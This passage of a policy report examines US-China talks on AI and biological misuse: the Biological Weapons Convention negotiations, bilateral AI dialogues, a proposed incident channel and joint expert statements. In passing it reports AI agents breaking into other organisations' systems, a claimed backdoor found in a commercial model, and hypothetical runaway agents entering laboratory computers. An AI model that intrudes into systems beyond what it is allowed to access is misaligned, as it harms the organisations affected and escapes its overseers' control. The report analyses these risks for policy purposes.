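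The committee would also need members who understand both AI and biology, and governments might choose loyal officials instead. The experts would declare conflicts of interest, but negotiators have not agreed on what should happen if someone doesn't. Regional balance is also difficult because Russia now forms a group of its own and CBW Events reports widespread concern about using the Convention's regional groups to choose the committee. The United States opposes any reference to geographical or gender balance, while Niger, South Africa, Panama and others insist on both.

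Some delegations want the experts' reports to require consensus, though many of them would accept a report that sets out different views. Allowing different views would be better for AI, where the evidence is uncertain and changes quickly, because requiring unanimity would encourage vague conclusions. If American and Chinese experts disagreed about the danger of open-weight models, a clear account of their reasons could show which further tests might settle the matter.

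Outside the mechanism, the proposed measures on science are mostly voluntary. The October 2025 draft encourages states to watch "emerging and converging technologies", share their assessments and promote codes of conduct. These measures do not name AI. The draft also welcomed the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct that scientists in China and the United States helped to write. In August the United States proposed deleting that sentence, while China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept.

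### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He added that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

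There has been little sign of the proposal in the negotiations. The draft report issued eight days after the speech does not mention an AI system in its section on verification. Guthrie's reports on the two sessions of 2026 describe American positions on several subjects but no American plan for such a system. When the August session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran on attacks on medical and biological facilities.

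AI could still help with verification by translating the parties' yearly declarations and comparing them with scientific papers, patents, trade records and satellite images. The Implementation Support Unit could not do this on a large scale with its present staff of four. The comparison might reveal, for example, that researchers had published work from a high-security laboratory that their government had not declared. Other governments could then ask for an explanation under Article V, though many discrepancies would probably be clerical mistakes.

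Finding a hidden weapons programme would be much harder. If 5 of 10,000 relevant sites worldwide were doing weapons work, an AI system that flagged 90 per cent of those sites and 5 per cent of the others would flag four or five sites correctly and about 500 wrongly. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone would have to investigate the flagged sites, and the Convention has no inspectors. Developers would also struggle to measure the system's accuracy, because they have few confirmed weapons programmes to test it on.

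The system would also depend on evidence that a cheating government could withhold or falsify. Many parties do not submit yearly declarations, and scientists in a secret programme are unlikely to publish their work. An AI system can search the available records more thoroughly than people can, but it cannot determine from them what happens inside a building that nobody has visited.

The hardest part of Trump's promise may be building a system that "everyone can trust". Russia and China would have reason to suspect that an American system favoured American interests or collected intelligence, and Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. A third party of the kind Coe and Vaynman suggest might help. In this case it would be an international body that ran a model all parties had examined and reported only whether a declaration was consistent with other evidence. But states would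 first have to agree on what data to provide, and Washington's doubts about binding measures make it harder to require that data from anyone.

Critics therefore have good reason to say the proposal has little substance so far. A modest version could begin without a treaty, because much of the relevant information is already public. The October 2025 draft encourages states to test verification measures voluntarily and report the results to the proposed group on verification. The United States could first use AI to check its own declarations, then publish the method and error rate and invite other countries to repeat the test.

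### The final session and the 2027 conference

UNODA lists the Working Group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the group's last five days of negotiating time. The annual meeting of the parties follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

Guthrie thinks agreement is achievable if all delegations have the political will, and notes that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time is short. By his account, only Russia and Iran have objected to the general direction of the talks. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the Convention. But in August the United States was the only delegation holding out on some points, so pressure on Russia and Iran would not be enough to produce a deal.

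If the package succeeds, Meyer wants the 2027 conference to put parts of it into effect immediately. The science mechanism might then begin work within a year or two. The first appointments will need special arrangements, because the chair is supposed to help choose the experts before the conference that creates the mechanism.

Bencini warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might be better, and Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members could create a scientific body without negotiating a cooperation mechanism. But because the Protocol bans the use of biological weapons and not their development, the body's advice would be better suited to investigating an attack than to preventing people from using AI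 to prepare one.

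## Government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China can also discuss AI without waiting for the Convention's other 187 parties, and have done so on and off since 2023. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The dialogue and the channel could both cover biological misuse, but neither government mentions biology in its published account of what they agreed on AI.

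The table sorts the main items from these talks, none of which is a treaty, by how firmly they commit governments. A government will find it harder to disown a commitment that both sides have put in writing than one that a single official described in an interview, and an official's hopes for the next meeting are not a commitment.

| Occasion | Subject | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Risks and governance of AI | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
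| **Lima, November 2024** | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | New government talks on AI | China's announcement and American remarks; not in the White House fact sheet |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | Written accounts from both governments |
| **Speech in New York, 10 November 2026** | Exchange of methods for testing models before release | American statement of intention |
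| **Shenzhen, 19 November 2026** | Human involvement in military decisions | American account in an interview |

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Biden and President Xi Jinping set up a channel for consultations on AI in November 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement, specific project or new rules.

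Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November by agreeing that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and it covered only forces they already commanded. An equivalent promise on biology would require more of both governments, because to keep AI from helping terrorists they would have to influence private companies and universities, including those that publish their models for anyone to download.

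The talks then lapsed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an April 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reported that the Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the talks.

AI talks returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit, but the American fact sheet on the summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths and does not mention AI.

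*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", with both claiming stability but meaning different things by it. Such ambiguity can help leaders restart a relationship, but it is less useful for biosecurity, where officials would need to know exactly which events and models they were discussing.

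### The Washington agreement

US and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September to prepare for the next summit. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI".

The next day, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers of AI, and gave as examples uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors", according to the news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Non-state actors would include a terrorist who used AI to prepare a biological attack, but the only kind of attack Bessent specified was a cyberattack.

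After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, each government published a list of outcomes. The American list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", sets the next exchange for no later than November, and provides for a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese list has the same three elements, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This is the firmest result of the talks so far, because if either government failed to follow through, the other could point to that government's own list.

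The lists use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list still calls it artificial intelligence. When reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not say China would adopt the term.

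### Where biology appears

Neither list mentions biology in its passage on AI. Among Chinese officials, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, came closest to doing so when he said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Biological terrorism would fall under misuse, but so might foreign propaganda or espionage.

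Unofficial texts by journalists and scholars have been more specific than the governments' statements. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a preview of the November summit by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, listed AI help with biological weapons among the risks that concern both countries. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses AI and biological risks immediately after discussing cyberattacks.

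The silence probably does not reflect disagreement about whether the danger exists. China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the American AI Action Plan both discuss biological misuse. Both governments also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the first global summit on AI safety. In it, 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Russia was not among them.

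More likely, biology is missing because the lists are very short and cyberattacks dominated the news in the months before the summit, after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. American and Chinese officials could put biology on the agenda without reopening the September agreement, since biology is clearly one of the "risks" they have agreed to discuss. Until they do, the agreement gives no official in either country a specific duty to prepare for a biological case.

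### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, both reported the remarks. This is the stated intention most relevant to biosecurity, because pre-release tests of leading American models already cover biology, but China has not publicly committed to such an exchange.

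Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

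Xinhua's account is compatible with Bessent's but more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention armed forces. Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear, because he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Only the first phrase would apply to a machine selecting a single target.

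Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump described the result as "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump did not list these regulations. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

It is unclear whether the new dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. News reports describe a meeting of the two leaders, but no separate session where officials discussed AI. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might mean only the leaders' meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and energy, which left little time for the details of model testing. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

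Russia has no part in the dialogue. Frudd mentions a three-way meeting between Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin after the Shenzhen meeting, but the understandings on AI that he reports are only between the United States and China. Russia's absence is reasonable for rules about models, since few of the leading ones are Russian, but it is a more serious problem for warnings about a biological attack, which could begin in Russia or spread there.

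### How the incident channel could handle a biological case

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP consulted before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

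For biology, the governments could agree to give notice of four kinds of event:

- a credible attempt to use AI to prepare a biological attack, if the suspect, the materials or the target may be in the other country
- the theft or accidental release of a model whose developer considers it capable of serious help with biological weapons
- an AI agent's unauthorised entry into the computers of a laboratory or DNA supplier in the other country
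- an outbreak in which investigators suspect a designed organism.

The threshold would have to be high enough to exclude the many alarming questions that chatbots receive and refuse, or officials would soon learn to ignore the messages. Deliberate publication of a capable model is a harder case. Washington might consider it an incident if the model's safeguards were weak, while Beijing would probably consider it a lawful business decision. The channel would be easier to start if it covered attacks, thefts and accidents, and left disputes about publication to the dialogue.

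An American AI company might close an account because the user seems to be planning an attack, and find signs that he has ordered material from a Chinese supplier. The company would tell the FBI, which would check the evidence and pass a summary to the American contact point. That office would call its Chinese counterpart, which would ask the police to find the customer and ask the supplier to hold the order. The Chinese side would then report back so that the Americans know whether the danger has passed.

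Each step could fail. The American government can warn China only about what it knows, and no federal law requires AI companies to report such cases. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so European governments are more likely to hear in time. The choice of contact point also matters, because a call about a pathogen should reach police and health authorities within hours, and the officials Sedensky names in his account of the New York talks deal with finance and trade.

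The message could be short. The recipient would need to know what kind of event had happened, when, whether it was over, which model or supplier was involved, and what help the caller wanted. The message would not need to include the user's conversations with the model or any biological detail, which could spread dangerous knowledge and reveal how the company detects misuse. If a model had been stolen, the recipient would want to know roughly what it could do, but the caller would be more reluctant to share this because it might describe the most advanced system in the caller's country.

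A fast explanation could also prevent a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, doubts that either government could now convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Such mistrust would be especially dangerous if the agents had entered a laboratory that stores pathogens. The September summit produced a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which could provide a second channel for explanations if the laboratory were military.

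### Why a state might stay silent

A government that discovers an incident has to weigh the good a warning would do against the trouble it would cause at home and abroad. It gains by giving a warning if

p × r × L > c.

Here p is the chance that its suspicion is correct, L is the loss an attack would cause its own population, r is the proportion of that loss that a warning would prevent, and c is the loss from giving the warning. As an illustration, L could be 1,000 and c could be 15.

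| Stage | p | r | Expected gain | Warn if c is 15? | Warn if c is 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early suspicion | 5% | 20% | 10 | No | Yes |
| Strong evidence | 50% | 10% | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| People are already ill | 100% | 1% | 10 | No | Yes |

With the higher cost, the government calls only between the first and last stages, because at first it may be wrong and at the end the warning would come too late to do much good. If the two governments could reduce the cost to 5, it would call at every stage, including the first, when the other side would have the most time to act.

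Governments have several reasons to hesitate before warning a rival about an AI risk. A warning may expose an intelligence source or an embarrassing failure at a leading company. It may also give the rival an argument for restricting that company's products. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for AI-based attacks, so a Chinese official might expect American officials to use an admission about a Chinese model in a speech. American officials have similar reasons for caution. According to Tsinghua CISS, China's National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

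The governments could make it easier to send a notice by agreeing to keep messages confidential and not to treat a notice as an admission of guilt or an accusation. They could begin with technical contacts, so that an uncertain report would not need a minister's approval. Regular test messages would also help, because officials who have used a line routinely are less likely to see a call as a dramatic step.

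The channel would help little if the government itself were responsible, as in the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It is best suited to terrorism, theft and accidents at companies, where both governments want the danger to end and disagree mainly about who should take the blame.

### What the dialogue should try to achieve

The most ambitious aim would be to limit the models themselves. Some American politicians want this, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The president does not want such limits, and The Straits Times reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that the best defence against Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. An arms control treaty for AI therefore seems unlikely, and Kyle Chan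 of the Brookings Institution told AFP that it was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Agreed red lines would require less of governments. Each would promise to prevent certain outcomes, such as an AI system giving a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon, but would decide for itself how to do so. The lines would be hard to define. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding on military AI but warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions humans must make. "Serious help" would equally need a definition, because a model that summarises a textbook and one that corrects a failed experiment both provide some help.

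Red lines and incident reports both depend on a shared vocabulary. The episode over "super intelligence" shows how easily a name can become a matter of prestige. Technical terms should be easier to agree on, because presidents have no personal stake in how a safety incident is defined. Officials could write a short bilingual glossary and test it on invented cases. If the American and Chinese teams disagreed about whether a case required a warning, they would find out before a real incident occurred.

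Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices is more useful but riskier, because joint evaluations can expose the sensitive techniques that Bucknall and colleagues warned about. The two governments could more safely compare procedures, such as how long before release a developer tests a model, whether outsiders take part, and who can delay the release after a bad result. Each side could also present its tests of a model no longer near the frontier. Chinese officials would learn how American companies reach the judgements they publish only in summary, and American officials would learn whether Chinese developers test for biological uplift at all.

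The two sides also have different ideas about why they are talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it may lead officials in Beijing to disclose less. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese state media and commentators think the United States sought the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. Bessent, by contrast, says the United States is able to talk because it is ahead.

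If Bessent is right, American interest in the talks may fade as the gap between the two countries' models narrows. Chan agrees that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve discussions. For biosecurity, though, a narrower gap makes the talks more valuable to Americans, because anyone will be able to download more capable Chinese models. The administration has not made that case publicly. A shared vocabulary, a definition of an incident and a comparison of testing procedures would be worth having whichever country is ahead, and the leading country would give up very little to get them.

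### AI summits and the United Nations

Larger forums have done less on this subject since Bletchley. At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement mentioning models that could help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. China took part but did not sign. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Sandia paper cites Vice President JD Vance's remarks there as a sign that Washington might prefer to move away from multilateral governance.

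Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

China presents itself as the defender of international cooperation on AI, and has some evidence for this. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. But China risks little by supporting the United Nations while the United States is sure to oppose binding rules, so its position is weaker evidence of what it would accept than it seems. In 2024, under Biden, the United States and China backed each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI,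 neither of which was binding.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose rules. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot examine state weapons programmes, but it can examine the risk that a civilian model might help a terrorist. It could therefore assess the evidence on biological misuse before the Biological Weapons Convention has its own science body, using companies' published tests even if the American government refuses to cooperate.

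## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

The official US-China talks on AI have produced no text that mentions biology, but unofficial talks have produced several. In these Track II dialogues, academics, company staff and former officials can discuss ideas without committing their governments. Experts from both countries have jointly endorsed compulsory synthesis screening, restricted access to the riskiest AI capabilities, and the view that nobody should ever create one kind of organism. How well these endorsements predict government positions depends on who attended the talks and what they left out.

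### The joint statement of February 2026

In November 2025, American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations met in Beijing to discuss biosecurity. NTI ran the dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is formally non-governmental but has close links to China's foreign ministry. The co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, later signed NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). In it they call on the international community to:

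- make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing biology
- take part in joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI, and strengthen safety and security standards
- invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI used in biology
- pursue mandatory screening of synthesis orders and customers, in line with each country's laws and practices
- support experts in writing joint standards for the oversight of dual-use research
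- develop national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life
- train more biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The call for mandatory screening is the most concrete in the statement. In making it, each organisation asked its own government to go beyond what it required at the time. But because the call refers to each country's laws and practices, a government could claim to have answered it with a rule that covers only some buyers, as the American policy of November 2026 does.

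NTI and CACDA address only non-state actors in the statement. They do not mention state weapons programmes, verification, export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. They also do not discuss whether developers should publish the weights of capable models. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the biological risks of open models are still largely neglected and that both countries would gain from managing them together.

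These omissions probably made the agreement possible. Neither side loses anything by condemning terrorists, but a sentence on export controls would have required the Americans to criticise their government's policy or the Chinese to accept it. A sentence on the Convention might have revived the old dispute over verification. The statement is therefore useful evidence that experts in both countries fear the same misuse by terrorists, but it gives almost no indication of whether either government would let the other inspect its laboratories.

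### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms, while a mirror organism would use the opposite ones. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a living mirror cell.

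In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make, might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and have few natural enemies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reaffirm "the shared view that such organisms should never be created". They also want to support experts outside government who are working on rules.

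Agreement was easier because no one can make mirror organisms yet. No company sells them, no army's plans depend on them, and a country that released one could not expect to protect its own population. The ban on blinding lasers had a similar advantage.

Agreeing on where research must stop will be harder. Banning only the finished mirror-image organism would let a laboratory complete nearly every step towards making one, while banning all mirror-image chemistry would end promising medical work. Experts can probably draft a sensible boundary, but governments would still have to enforce it in their own laboratories and trust that others were doing the same.

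The chance for early agreement on general AI models has largely passed, because companies already earn money from them and have published the weights of many. Early agreement may still be possible on narrower capabilities. For example, American and Chinese experts could declare that nobody should train a model to design pathogens worse than natural ones, since no legitimate business would have to give up a product.

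### The London statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together prominent computer scientists from China and the West since October 2023. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed its statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that many other researchers signed it.

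Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang urge states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and say the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination. They consider cyberattacks more urgent and expect the same pattern in biology "on a slower timeline". Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the English and Chinese texts in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

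Their account of the biological evidence is broadly accurate but selective. They write that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on written tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, and that by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That fits the secondary results of the Boston trial, but they leave out its main result, which showed no benefit from AI.

The proposed measures are more detailed than those of NTI and CACDA:

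- **Access:** until broader defences mature, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets.
- **Closed models:** developers should strengthen refusals, verify users' identities and monitor for misuse.
- **Open-weight models:** developers should study and adopt ways to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data.
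- **Evaluation:** leading AI countries should be able to test how much models help both experts and non-experts. Authorities should get early access to potentially dangerous systems, under graded oversight similar to laboratory biosafety levels.
- **Screening:** governments should coordinate on comprehensive, mandatory synthesis screening as an immediate priority.
- **Defence:** governments should invest in detecting and containing attacks, especially in regions with weak biosecurity, without advancing offensive capabilities in the process.

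The proposal for open-weight models matters most for diplomacy, because Chinese scientists signed it and it would affect Chinese developers more than American ones. It would still allow anyone to publish weights. The signatories think filtering may slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers develop better safeguards, but concede that it is not a lasting solution on its own.

The signatories propose stricter measures for cyberattacks than for biological threats. Models that cross an agreed threshold of cyber capability would need testing before release and might face a delay, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The biological measures would give the authorities early access but no power to delay a release. This gap is strange because the signatories point out that nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model.

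The two language versions also define non-state actors differently, which could matter in a negotiation. In the English version, they include individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that attacks a foreign laboratory on a government's orders might therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Tsinghua AIR describes the Chinese text as an official translation, so even a carefully prepared document can leave two governments with different ideas of whom it covers.

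At an earlier IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries issued a statement opposing AI systems that would help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. That limit would apply to a state's weapons scientists as well as to terrorists. The London statement is more practical but covers fewer of the people who might misuse AI.

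### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Two American and two Chinese participants later published essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The essays include disagreements that a joint statement would usually leave out.

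In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common guidelines for what models may output on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. He warns that without them, attackers will practise "safety arbitrage" by choosing whichever country's models are least restrictive. He also wants the United States and China to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency channels. An attacker might make an operation look like the other country's work, and a quick call could prevent mistaken retaliation.

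Sharing information would be difficult in practice because the details Chan suggests include example prompts and outputs, which are among the most sensitive things a company could hand over. He notes that the two countries have worked together before against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though only to a limited degree.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough, because laboratories and computers are hard to monitor. He suggests screening people who want to use advanced synthesis tools and relying on "societal verification" of what leading scientists are doing. He thinks even these measures will probably work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he even recommends that China and Taiwan find a political arrangement both can accept. If he is right, biosecurity cooperation has to wait for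 progress on a much harder problem, but the smallpox campaign is a good reason to think he overstates this.

The Chinese contributors are more optimistic about cooperation but more worried that it could limit AI development. Qi Haotian suggests starting with small steps, such as each country separately adopting safeguards for chemical and biological outputs, and discussing hypothetical scenarios in Track II meetings. He insists that safeguards must not hold back legitimate development or widen the technology gap between countries. Zheng Lefeng writes that the aim should be to keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, not to limit either country's AI development. He thinks bilateral cooperation is not enough because AI spreads too widely, and he wants to extend any understanding through the United Nations.

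All four accept safeguards against biological misuse and disagree mainly about how far restrictions should go. Synthesis screening would easily meet Qi's condition. Meeting it would be harder under a rule that only vetted institutions may use the best biological tools, unless scientists in poorer countries had a realistic way to qualify.

### Who takes part

Agreement among people who sign Track II statements is unsurprising, because organisers generally invite people who think talking is worthwhile, and anyone who dislikes the final text can decline to sign it. The statements are also not independent of one another, because they share people and organisers. NTI co-organised the Beijing dialogue and also runs the AIxBio Global Forum. More than 35 experts supported the forum's 2025 statement on AI and the life sciences, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. Yao signed both that statement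 and the London one.

When experts agree on an easy measure, their agreement reveals little about whether their governments will adopt it. Suppose an observer thinks two governments are 30 per cent likely to adopt a measure. Experts would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if the governments were going to adopt it, and 70 per cent of the time if they were not. An endorsement then raises the observer's estimate only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.49), or about 36 per cent.

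Now suppose the measure is mutual inspection of biodefence laboratories, and the observer again starts with a 30 per cent estimate that governments will adopt it. If experts would endorse it 20 per cent of the time when governments were going to adopt it and only 2 per cent of the time otherwise, an endorsement raises the estimate to about 81 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why a joint text is more informative when it includes a measure that at least one government would normally resist.

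Chinese participants mostly work at state universities or bodies with government ties, and are unlikely to sign anything their government strongly opposes. CACDA's support for mandatory screening therefore suggests that Beijing can at least tolerate the idea. American participants are freer to disagree with their government, so their signatures are weaker evidence of what Washington would accept.

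Many of the best-connected Americans in these talks served in an earlier administration. Colin Kahl, whose remarks to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue Chan builds on, was a senior Pentagon official under President Biden. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that American and Chinese scholars, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of MIT, spoke about existential risks from AI at a public meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the meeting, but he does not speak for the administration that would have to negotiate.

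### Whether proposals become policy

Recent proposals have had mixed results. The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024) urged the two governments to begin their official AI talks with systems that could help terrorists build biological or chemical weapons. More than two years later, their published outcomes on AI still omitted the subject. In September 2026, the governments agreed to create an incident channel, which resembles Chan's proposal. But hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy, and nothing shows that this one came from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

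The longest test of such talks is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed them with scientists from many countries and completed them in 2021. The ten principles include ethics, respect for the law, training, the publication of results and the duties of research institutions. The InterAcademy Partnership has endorsed the guidelines, which universities and scientific societies can adapt for their own codes.

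In August 2026 the United States tried to remove a mention of the guidelines from the Working Group's report. Beijing has promoted the guidelines at the Convention, which may have made a joint project look like a Chinese one. The guidelines can still influence laboratories, because universities can adopt a code of conduct without a treaty. But if a voluntary text with no inspections meets this much resistance, experts' agreement on a more demanding measure is weak evidence that governments will accept it.

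Unofficial contacts achieved more during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of nuclear war. That manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control for decades. The comparison is flattering, and Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the Venice meeting.

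A better precedent may be a 1986 experiment in which an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American scientists to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The experiment showed that the Soviet government would accept some foreign monitoring on its territory, a year before the superpowers signed a missile treaty with on-site inspections. It was more informative than a declaration because it required the government's permission. American and Chinese synthesis companies could try something similar on a small scale by running the same screening test and publishing both results.

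### Information and image

Sceptics suspect that governments tolerate Track II talks mainly to learn about the other side or to look responsible. Both motives are plausible. NTI lists mutual understanding and the sharing of national perspectives among the purposes of the Beijing dialogue, and participants can pass on what they hear to officials. This can be useful, because a government that learns how its rival thinks about terrorism is less likely to misread a warning. But as in the official talks, suspicious participants may disclose less.

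Concern for image is harder to distinguish from real interest, because a government with either motive would make similar statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns on AI risk, presents a series of official Chinese remarks as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. They include Xi's 2026 call to prevent "abuses and malicious use" of AI. Such remarks are easy to make and do not commit China to any particular safeguard.

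A law requiring screening would be better evidence, since Chinese suppliers would have to pay for the checks and turn some customers away. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) has endorsed the idea, so Chinese officials could adopt it without appearing to give in to American pressure.

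## Export controls and mistrust as obstacles

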